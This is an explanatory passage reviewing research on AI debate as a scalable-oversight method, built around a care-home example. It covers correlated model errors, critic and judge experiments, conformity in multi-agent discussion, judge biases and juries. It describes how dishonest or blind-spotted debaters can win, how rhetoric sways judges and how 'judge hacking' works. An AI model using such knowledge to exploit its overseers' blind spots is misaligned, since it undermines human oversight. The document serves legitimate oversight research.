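A few results come closer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* includes a test that scores models against people's judgments of which answers were safer. The errors of six leading models had an average correlation of 0.41 on this test, almost the same as on the general test, but the models' accuracy fell from 89% to 68%. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions matched, and compared some of these ratings with their own. The models' deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65, and whether two models came from the same company made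 no clear difference. Both figures may be too high, because if a human rating is odd, every model that disagrees with it counts as making the same error.

Strimling and colleagues also found correlated errors about everyday social norms, measured against the average of many people's judgments. These results give no reason to think that models from different developers share fewer errors about values than about facts, though they don't establish that the models share more.

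Like the earlier tests of moral judgment, these three studies state the issue to be judged, whereas the care home plan fails because nobody raises it. Song's missing functions are the closest comparison, and reviewers found few of them, but it is easier to list what a piece of software should do than what matters to 60 residents. None of these studies gave models plans with an unmentioned harm to people and counted how often copies of one model, or models from different developers, all failed to mention it.

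## What have debate experiments found when debaters lack the answer?

Most debate experiments can't show directly what happens when both debaters miss a flaw, because the researchers made sure one debater had the right answer to defend. In a more recent experiment, the debaters had to decide for themselves what was true, and debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising errors.

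### Giving one debater the truth

Irving and colleagues wanted to test debate on questions too hard for the judge, but in 2018 most AI systems were weaker than people. They therefore gave the debaters information the judge lacked, as a substitute for greater reasoning ability. In their game with handwritten digits, only the debaters could see the whole image. One debater always defended the true digit, and that debater won 88.9% of the time.

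The honest debater did so well partly because the opponent had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it. When the opponent could change its claim during the game, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time. The lies that succeeded mostly involved eights and nines. Debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so when the opponent passed off a 5 as an 8, the honest debater could see the gap that an 8 would have filled but had no way to point it out.

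Later experiments hid a story from the judge instead of an image. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters and judges, most of them from New York University's debate team. Two debaters read a science fiction story, and each defended one of two answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose, which made up 3.5% of the story on average. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancy, where a lone consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

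In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with AI debaters. The table shows how often the judges were right.

| | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also had the models write several versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. This made judges more accurate after debates but less accurate after consultancies, in which one model argues unopposed. Greater skill therefore favoured the truth when an opponent could argue back, as we would expect if honesty wins debates.

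Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate still helps when the judge sees the same material as the debaters. Weaker models judged stronger ones on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, code and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every set, but it was clearly better than the judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. On the other questions, its advantage over the judge alone was small or absent. Even for questions about a text, debate did no better than letting the judge read it. Much of the benefit in the hidden-story experiments therefore probably came from debaters passing on evidence that the judge lacked.

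### Why assigned sides hide a shared blind spot

Suppose two copies of a model give the same wrong answer to one question in five. An experiment with assigned sides can't reveal this, because one copy still has to defend the right answer to those questions. If the copies could choose, both would defend the wrong answer and the judge would hear no objection. In the care home, assigning sides would mean giving Bob plan G and telling him to argue that F is worse. This might make him search harder for a reason, but only if somebody had already listed the better plan.

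Both hidden-story experiments used only questions that every reader had answered correctly when given enough time, so anyone who read the story carefully could find the evidence. In the care home example, however, neither debater finds the problem with plan F by reading the plan carefully.

Debaters missed evidence even though they were mostly experienced, had the text in front of them and were competing to rise in a ranking. Michael and colleagues examined the roughly two dozen debates in which the judge chose wrongly. In 46% of them, the debater defending the right answer had failed to use important evidence from the story. Michael and colleagues expect such mistakes to become rarer as debaters improve, which is plausible for evidence in a short story. It is less clear that this would hold for a debater that doesn't know which answer is right or what kind of evidence to look for. The researchers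 also caution that debate might work differently on political and ethical questions.

In one part of their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues let a debater defend the answer it would have given by itself and had its opponent argue for the other. When the debater chose wrongly, judges were much better at noticing than in the matching version of consultancy, where they were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen rightly or wrongly. This is encouraging because a debater that chose the wrong answer was probably making a sincere mistake.

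However, the opponent had to argue against the wrong answer, and since each question had only two, that meant defending the right one. A copy free to agree with the mistake might have done so.

### When the critic has to decide

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a proposer writes a solution to a problem, and a critic running on the same model reads it and decides whether to agree. Nobody tells either of them the right answer. They argue for their own positions in two rounds, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The judge can see the whole problem and the solution, so the critic can't help by revealing hidden text. In the version without a critic, the proposer defends the same solution alone.

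The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from a test called ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must work out the rule that turns one grid into another. They could check every solution automatically, but the judge had to decide without that check.

They scored the judges with a measure called macro-F1, because accuracy can flatter a judge that approves everything. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves all 100. Its accuracy is 75%. F1 counts how well the judge identifies one type of solution:

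F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

The F1 score for correct solutions is 150 / 175, or 86%. For incorrect solutions it is zero, because the judge never identified one. Macro-F1, the average of the two, is 43%.

The table shows how much the critic raised this score for each of five pairs of models. The last two columns, from a review of correct verdicts, show how often the judge had worked through the solution itself.

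| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from the critic, in points | Judge checked, without a critic | Judge checked, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
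| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, because the judge then did better without a critic. The small changes for the last two pairs could easily be due to chance.

In those two pairs, the critic was little or no better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. Both judges also checked less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise its opinion instead. In the other three pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge, and the judge kept checking. The paper proposes that debate needs both a critic that can add to what the judge already knows and a judge that tests what the critic says. Since the same two pairs lacked both, the experiment can't show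 how much each one matters.

Every debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them. Models that solved 60% to 74% of the problems could correctly classify 76% to 91% of the solutions. This was also true of the two pairs in which debate didn't help, so the gap doesn't explain when debate helps. A critic may well spot a mistake in a solution it couldn't have written, but this helps only if the judge would have missed the mistake.

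Where debate did help, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. A judge that relies this heavily on the critic will usually miss what the critic misses. The researchers also gave the first pair's debates to a stronger judge, the same size as the debaters. Without a critic, this judge scored 80.5%, while the original judge scored 69.2%. With a critic, the two judges scored almost the same, 83.7% and 83.3%. The gain from debate shrank from 14 points to about three because the new judge could already see most of what the critic pointed out.

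When critics were wrong, they had usually agreed with an incorrect solution rather than invented a fault in a correct one. Bob fails the same way in the care home, and his agreement could itself do harm. As a judge, Claude Opus 4.5 tended to reject correct solutions to puzzles it couldn't solve. Hearing the critic's opening verdict made it accept 33 percentage points more of the correct solutions, but also 8.5 points more of the incorrect ones. The second increase amounts to only about four puzzles, so it may be chance. Still, a manager with doubts about plan F might dismiss those doubts on hearing that a second system had found nothing wrong.

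Almost all the benefit came from what the critic noticed on first reading. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. A second advocate did not provide the same benefit as a critic. When two proposers each wrote and defended a solution to the programming problems, the stronger judge's score hardly changed and the weaker judge's score fell by 5.6 points. The 2018 proposal relies on a long exchange to bring out hidden flaws, but here a critic that missed a flaw at first was unlikely to expose it later. The paper leaves open whether rebuttals would be more useful in training.

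This is the most direct evidence that the critic must recognise the flaw, but it rests on five pairs of models. The paper calls its explanation a hypothesis that fits these pairs. The puzzles were also much harder than the programming problems, so the critic's advantage over the judge is hard to separate from other differences in ability. For the two pairs without a clear gain, the data rule out gains larger than about three to five points, but not smaller ones. The paper doesn't claim that the result carries over to tasks without automatic checks.

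It recommends that developers, before relying on debate, test whether the critic beats the judge. For value errors, they would have to run this test separately on each kind of flaw, since a good average can hide a kind that the critic never finds.

### Groups that discuss and vote

In much of the research on "debate" between AI models, several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and take a vote. These studies don't test the argument that honesty wins, because there is no judge to persuade and no model gains when another is wrong. They do show what happens to a shared error when models discuss their answers without competing.

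*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, discussion does not change each AI agent's expected accuracy. In the paper's mathematical model, an agent gives each possible answer a weight and picks an answer at random in proportion to the weights. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

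Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five give the right answer. Adding three to the first weight and two to the second makes them 6 and 4, which is still 60%. If four agents happen to be right, the figure rises to 70%, and if only two are right it falls to 50%, but the average change across all possible outcomes is zero. A majority vote before any discussion would be right 68% of the time.

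Choi and colleagues' experiments on seven benchmarks, with two small models in groups of five, are consistent with this. One model's average accuracy was 72% for a single agent, 74% for the best form of discussion and 77% for a simple vote. The other model's was 62%, 70% and 72%. On a benchmark that asked the models to predict which answers people prefer, no method got more than 54% right.

The proof treats a message from another agent as one more vote, however good its argument. A sound argument should count for more, and sometimes it does. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave groups of models logic puzzles about characters who always lie, always tell the truth or do either. Discussion raised the share of puzzles they solved completely from 17% to 69% when there were four characters, and from 3% to 36% when there were eight. A stronger model broke ties, which may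 explain part of the gain.

The models in this study went through the puzzle one character at a time, so they could check each other's reasoning at every step. Yet they rarely resisted a wrong majority. Among the models Wu and colleagues give figures for, the best changed to the right answer in 34.4% of cases where the majority was wrong, and the weakest in 3.6%. When a group overturned a wrong majority, its final accuracy improved more than after any other kind of change.

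Discussion can also make errors more alike. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested three models. They had three copies of each model discuss questions for three rounds. In a second version, the copies reconsidered their answers for three rounds without seeing one another's. Discussion raised accuracy by about one percentage point over a vote on the first answers for two of the models, with no clear gain for the third. But all three copies agreed on a wrong answer more often after discussion than after reconsidering alone, by 3.1, 3.6 and 7.4 percentage points.

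Batra and colleagues express this loss of independence as a number of effective voters. If ρ is the correlation between the copies' being right or wrong, three copies are worth

3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent voters. After twelve rounds of discussion, on questions where the copies had disagreed at first, three copies were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 voters. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.90 to 0.97. Copies that reconsidered alone were worth 1.70 to 2.10 voters, a correlation of 0.21 to 0.38. Being copies therefore accounts for only part of the correlation, and reading each other's answers for much of the rest. When two copies started out against one and the group became unanimous, the original majority's answer prevailed 73% to 83% of the time, whether or not it was right.

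A group may even lose a right answer that one of its members has found. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested groups of ten copies of a model on difficult mathematics and science questions. In the worst case, with the model Ministral on mathematics, copies that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the others' reasoning. At least one copy had the right answer to 53% of the problems, but the group chose it for only 21%. Copies that revised their work alone before voting got 48% right.

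That case was exceptional. In the other five combinations of model and subject, copies abandoned right answers 7% to 21% of the time, and in three of the five they corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they abandoned right ones. But groups that discussed the questions never did better than groups whose members revised alone. All the models in this study and in Batra and colleagues' had ten billion parameters or fewer, so larger models may abandon right answers less often.

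These failures partly support making the copies compete, since a copy that was right would then have a reason to insist on its answer. Competition would help less in the groups where every copy was wrong from the start.

### False information given to everyone

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) came closest to planting an error that debaters share. They wrote short false passages that pointed to wrong answers and showed the same passage to one, two or all three copies of a model before a discussion. The questions covered common sense, general knowledge and moral judgment.

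When all three copies had read the passage, discussion didn't undo its falsehood. Their accuracy afterward was 16 to 45 percentage points lower than that of a single copy that hadn't read the passage, for all three models tested and all three kinds of question.

Discussion did undo some of the damage. When two or three copies had read the passage, groups that discussed the question beat groups that only voted by up to 24 points, though one of the models benefited much less than the others. Telling the copies that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points. When only one copy was misinformed, discussion did 7 to 12 points worse than voting on the moral questions. The other copies would have outvoted the misinformed one, but in discussion it sometimes persuaded them.

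The models probably recovered because they already knew enough to doubt the passage. They could answer most of the questions without it. Becker and colleagues also used only the most clearly misleading passages, so the losses are larger than a typical falsehood would cause. Unlike those passages, plan F contains no false statement for the care home debaters to doubt, so a warning about unreliable sources would not alert them to the residents' lunches.

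### The missing experiment

None of these experiments fully reproduced the care home case, in which two rival debaters can't see a flaw about human values that the judge would accept if told.

| Experiment | Rivals argue before a judge | Debaters choose what to defend | Researchers planted a shared error | Some questions concern values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden images and stories | Yes | No | No | No |
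| Code and puzzles | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Copies that discuss and vote | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| False passages | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An experiment could combine them by reversing the hidden-story design, so that the judge knows something the debaters don't. Suppose the residents of another care home leave their doors open in the evening to show that neighbours are welcome. The judge has read this in a long description of the home, but the debaters haven't. The question is how to improve fire safety, and one possible answer is to fit doors that close by themselves at six o'clock.

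The experiment would need four steps:

1. Show the plan to judges without any objection, and to others with one sentence about the open doors. Most should approve it in the first case and reject it in the second.
2. Ask the debaters to criticise the plan many times. If the objection never appears in 300 attempts, the researchers can be 95% confident that it appears less than 1% of the time.
3. Run debates in which neither debater, one debater or both have read about the doors.
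4. Compare the verdicts with those of judges who decide alone or hear only a proposer.

The experiment needn't be large. If judges approved the plan 70% of the time without a critic and 60% with one, about 360 debates of each kind would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

In the earlier game, Alice often did best by offering the flawed plan herself, because she knew Bob couldn't expose it. Debates with one informed debater would also test whether real debaters do the same, or instead offer the better plan and explain what is wrong with the other.

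Hiding a fact from the debaters is easy, but it makes them uninformed rather than unobservant. A closer match would use two debaters that have all the information but fail to connect it with what people care about. Researchers could look for such cases among mistakes that several models already share, such as misjudging mumbling at the cinema. They could also create one by training a model on examples in which nobody ever minds a certain kind of loss, and keep a copy without that training as an informed opponent.

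Debates in which neither debater had raised the objection beforehand would be the most informative. If the objection still never came up, hearing the debate would protect a judge no better than reading the plan alone. If it came up more often than in the 300 trial criticisms, competition would have led a debater to notice something it had previously missed. Repeating the debates after training would show whether practice makes this more common.

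## Can the judge catch what both debaters miss?

The judge in that experiment would know something about the residents that the debaters don't, as real judges sometimes will. The care home's manager sees every day who sits with whom at lunch, and might think of this while reading plan F even though neither Alice nor Bob mentions it. The earlier calculations left out this possibility because they assumed the manager thinks only about falls.

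### What the judge may take into account

If the manager has to decide who argued better using only what the debaters said, as a judge at a debating contest might, she can't count an objection that neither debater raised. Even if she remembered the lunches, she would have to ignore them, and F would still beat G 70% of the time.

Kenton and colleagues gave their judge more freedom by telling it to decide only whether Alice's original answer was correct. In the version without a critic, Bob never speaks but still wins if her answer is wrong. A judge with these instructions can reject an answer for a reason that nobody has raised.

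Suppose the manager has this freedom and thinks of the residents' company unprompted with probability m. The manager then prefers G 90% of the time, just as if a debater had raised the objection. F beats G with probability

0.7(1 − m) + 0.1m = 0.7 − 0.6m.

F beats G 58% of the time when m is 20%, and 40% of the time when m is 50%. Once m is above one third, F loses to G more often than it wins, so each debater does better by offering G, whatever the other offers. Training could teach both debaters to offer G without either of them learning what is wrong with F.

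A well-informed judge can therefore correct the debaters' incentives, but the correction comes from the manager rather than from the debate. A single AI system trained on the same manager's ratings could learn the same lesson without an opponent. Debate was supposed to help people with flaws they can't spot unaided, but here it works only if the manager already sees the flaw without help.

The reward may also teach Bob the wrong thing. If he complains about staffing and the manager rejects F because of the lunches, training makes Bob more likely to complain about staffing again, although Alice at least learns to avoid F.

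If both debaters offer F, the manager's freedom doesn't change the rewards. One of them has to win, so each wins half the time, however bad the manager thinks the plan is. The rules would discourage F in this case only if they let the manager reject both answers.

Elasky and Nakasako let a judge reject both answers in debates about programming problems. Two copies of GPT-5-mini each wrote a solution, and a weaker model could approve both, one or neither. When both solutions were wrong, the judge's verdicts were right 62% of the time if the debaters defended their solutions separately, but only 11% of the time if they argued with each other. The researchers think that a judge who sees two confident debaters answering each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. Letting a judge reject both answers doesn't help much if it rarely does so, though these are small models and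 both solutions were wrong in fewer than a fifth of the debates.

The stronger judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also approved wrong answers more often than they rejected right ones.

### Knowledge that the AI lacks

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who consulted a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model could alone. One possible explanation is that people caught the model's mistakes by questioning it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* and suggest a simpler one, that people gave their own answers when they knew them and otherwise accepted the model's.

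On a test of factual knowledge, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. They did best when they sent none. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so this doesn't prove that people learned nothing by questioning the model, but it fits well with the simpler explanation that they already knew the answers they got right. The pattern didn't appear in a second test, which asked about long stories. Participants had no time to finish reading them, so they would seldom have known the answers themselves.

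Answering the questions you know and deferring to the model on the rest helps only while you know some answers that the model gets wrong. In a made-up example, a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and these are no easier for the model than the rest.

| Model alone | Person who defers when unsure | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 12 points |
| 80% | 86% | 6 points |
| 95% | 96.5% | 1.5 points |

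The gain shrinks as the model improves, and Recchia and colleagues conclude that this strategy won't provide meaningful oversight of more capable models. The manager's advantage may last longer than a lawyer's or a doctor's, because models have no written record of who sits with whom at lunch to learn from, but that knowledge helps only if the manager thinks to use it.

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people answered questions with help from GPT-3.5. They were right 69% of the time, worse than the model alone at 75%. People who also saw the model's arguments for both possible answers were right 73% of the time, which was not clearly different from the model alone.

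In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to check. Those with the suggestions got 73% of answers right, and those without got 74%. If they had accepted every answer from GPT-4, they would have scored 75%.

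After researching GPT-4's answer, people were more confident in it even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less than when it was right. Many took finding no contradicting information as support for the answer. One participant found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. Their searches were often poor. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions would have pointed a layperson in a useful direction.

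A judge can make the same mistake about an opponent's silence. A manager who reads F first and knows the system is usually right may look for signs that the plan will work, and count Bob's failure to object as one of them. Having the manager write down what residents care about before seeing any plan might help, though Recchia and colleagues didn't test this.

Their participants mostly worked outside their own fields, the models are now old, and neither experiment included a full debate. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which people using an oversight method did better than people who simply consulted a leading model arguing for its own answer.

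### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Debate can correct a judge's mistaken beliefs when one of the debaters is right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people on ten little-known subjects in science and technology. About half the participants began with the right general belief about the subject and half with the wrong one. Someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed, for example, is likely to misjudge a claim about US policy towards them in the 1970s.

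Each participant chose between two specific statements, read a debate and chose again. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancy version, the judge could question the consultant.

| What people did | Right before | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned a lone consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
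| Read a debate, then discussed it in a group | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate, with a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate alone and from the two kinds of vote were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues calculated the votes from judgments they had already collected, so the last two rows don't come from new participants. The people who read a debate alone happened to start below 50%, so part of their improvement may be chance.

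The consultant defended the false statement half the time, so people who always trusted it would have been right half the time. Recchia and colleagues recommend a harder comparison, a consultant that chooses its own answer, because it would be right more often.

In every debate, one of the two debaters defended the true statement, so the experiment shows that people will give up a wrong belief when somebody gives them good reasons. Carro and colleagues found that debate corrected far more beliefs than it reversed. This is encouraging for the care home, because an objection helps only if the manager accepts it. But in the care home's case, the manager has, or could have, the right concern, and both debaters argue as if it didn't exist. Carro and colleagues didn't test whether judges keep a correct belief when neither debater defends it.

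Human judges also respond to things unrelated to who is right. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative rhetoric shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it.

### When a model takes the judge's place

People can't judge every debate in a training run that needs hundreds of verdicts per step, so developers use a model as the judge and may train it to imitate human verdicts. The model could learn that plans like F tend to lose, even without learning why, but only if people had judged enough such plans and had often noticed the problem.

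A judge that misses the problem more often can reverse what the debaters learn. Suppose managers think of the residents' company 40% of the time. F then beats G 46% of the time, so the debaters do best by offering G. If the model that imitates the managers picks up the problem only half as often, F wins 58% of the time, and the debaters do best by offering F.

The judge model may also share the debaters' blind spots. *When does debate help a weak judge* says in its discussion that a critic is likely to be blind to the same errors as a judge from its own model family. If Alice, Bob and the judge all come from one family, the judge may lack the outside knowledge that made the manager useful.

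Carro and colleagues ran their test on model judges too, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models probably had most of the facts already, so the debates gave them little new information.

Carro and colleagues also instructed some model judges to hold a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. The judges had instructions both to stay in character and to change their minds for good reasons, so some may have kept the false belief only to stay in character. Even so, in most of these cases a judge that started with the wrong belief still held it after hearing a debater argue for the truth.

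### Asking several judges

If one human judge might miss the flaw, a developer could ask several. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists "moral blind spots" among the reasons human raters make systematic errors. It proposes research on pooling several people's judgments, weighting them by confidence and letting raters talk before they decide.

*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) examines the problem in debates that break a question into smaller ones. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the paper, systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and diverse juries might reduce the risk. If all the jurors shared a bias, adding more jurors with the same bias would not correct the error.

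When few people would think of an objection, how a jury reaches its verdict matters as much as its size. Suppose each juror independently has a 30% chance of thinking of the residents' company, and rejects F only if they think of it.

| Jurors | Most of them think of it | At least one thinks of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 22% | 66% |
| 7 | 13% | 92% |

If the jurors vote without talking, a larger jury is more likely to approve F, because the few who see the problem are outvoted. If they talk first, one person's remark about lunch can persuade the rest. Voting would help if each juror had a 70% chance of seeing the problem, since a jury of three would then reject F 78% of the time.

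In Carro and colleagues' experiment with people, discussion among jurors added nothing to what the debate had already achieved. But all the jurors in that experiment had read a debate in which somebody argued for the truth, so they had little to tell one another. When both debaters miss the flaw, a juror may be the only person who can mention it, so the result is at most weak evidence against discussion in the care home.

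The effect of discussion among model judges depended on who was on the jury. In juries of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who were right but outnumbered gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while judges who were wrong and outnumbered adopted it only 8.6% of the time. In juries of different models with different personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in these mixed juries but did not raise it in the uniform ones. Carro and colleagues varied the models and the personas together, so they can't tell which helped.

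Using several different models as judges doesn't guarantee a better verdict. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of whether answers were correct. The best jury of three scored 89.61% and the best single judge 89.55%, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) examined models that decide which of two texts is safer, and found that apologetic wording alone could skew a judge's preferences by up to 98%. Juries of several models were more robust and agreed better with people, but such wording still affected even the best ones.

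Choosing jurors who know different things about the care home, such as a resident, a relative and a night nurse, would probably help more than adding more managers. These jurors would sometimes disagree about what matters as well as about the facts. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists such contested values and biased judgment among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI.

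### Letting Bob overrule some of the answers

A protocol could allow for judges' mistakes instead of looking for better judges. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may therefore replace up to that fraction of their answers with whatever he likes. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only if she has an argument that would survive any such set of errors.

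Suppose Alice claims that most of the home's 60 residents would be content with a plan, and the manager answers for each resident. The manager thinks 33 would be content with plan F, but the true number is 28. For plan G, the manager correctly says 50. If ε is 10%, Bob can overrule six of the 60 answers. That leaves F with 27 contented residents, no longer a majority, while G still has 44. Bob doesn't need to know which of the manager's answers are wrong, since overruling any six of the 33 is enough.

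It is hard to decide whether the 10% refers to the questions people normally face or the ones trained debaters end up asking, a distinction Irving makes. People might be right about 99% of ordinary questions, but debaters could learn to ask mostly about the other 1%. Developers can see which questions the debaters ask, but they may not know what the normal mix looks like. For either set of questions, it is still an assumption that people are wrong no more than ε of the time.

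A broad set of questions can also give Bob too much power. If ε is only 1% but the set has 10,000 ordinary questions, he can overrule 100 answers, including those about all 60 residents, and defeat G as easily as F.

The researcher Wei Dai raised this worry in a comment on Irving's post, using an analogy from computer science. In the analogy, the debaters consult an oracle that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers are relevant to any one program, so Bob could overrule all of those. Alice would then struggle to establish anything about the program that she couldn't prove without the oracle. Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and asked whether Bob can choose what to overrule after seeing the question. Dai also asked which kinds of question have arguments that hold up despite such errors, and how an experiment could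 establish ε when many important questions have no known answers to compare with.

Irving replied only to the point about setting ε, and offered two options. Where a team with more expertise and time can give better answers, developers could compare these with ordinary ones to estimate the error rate roughly. Otherwise, they could raise ε until debate stopped making progress on useful tasks, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that the second option "isn't amazing", because it sets ε by what keeps the system competitive rather than by what is safe. The first would reveal the error in the care home only if the extra time or expertise led somebody to think of the lunches.

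Overruling answers works for the count of residents because Bob can overrule any six. It works less well when Alice's argument leaves something out, and the sampling protocols also failed on such arguments. Suppose she argues for F from four true facts, and the manager wrongly agrees that nothing else matters. If Bob can choose what to overrule after seeing the plan, he can overrule that one answer and win. But every argument for a plan needs the claim that nothing else matters, so he could defeat G in the same way.

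If Bob has to choose in advance and can overrule this answer for only one plan in 20, he needs to pick the plans that leave out something important. If he thinks F is complete, he has no reason to pick it. He is more likely to overrule the manager's answers about staffing, where he suspects a mistake.
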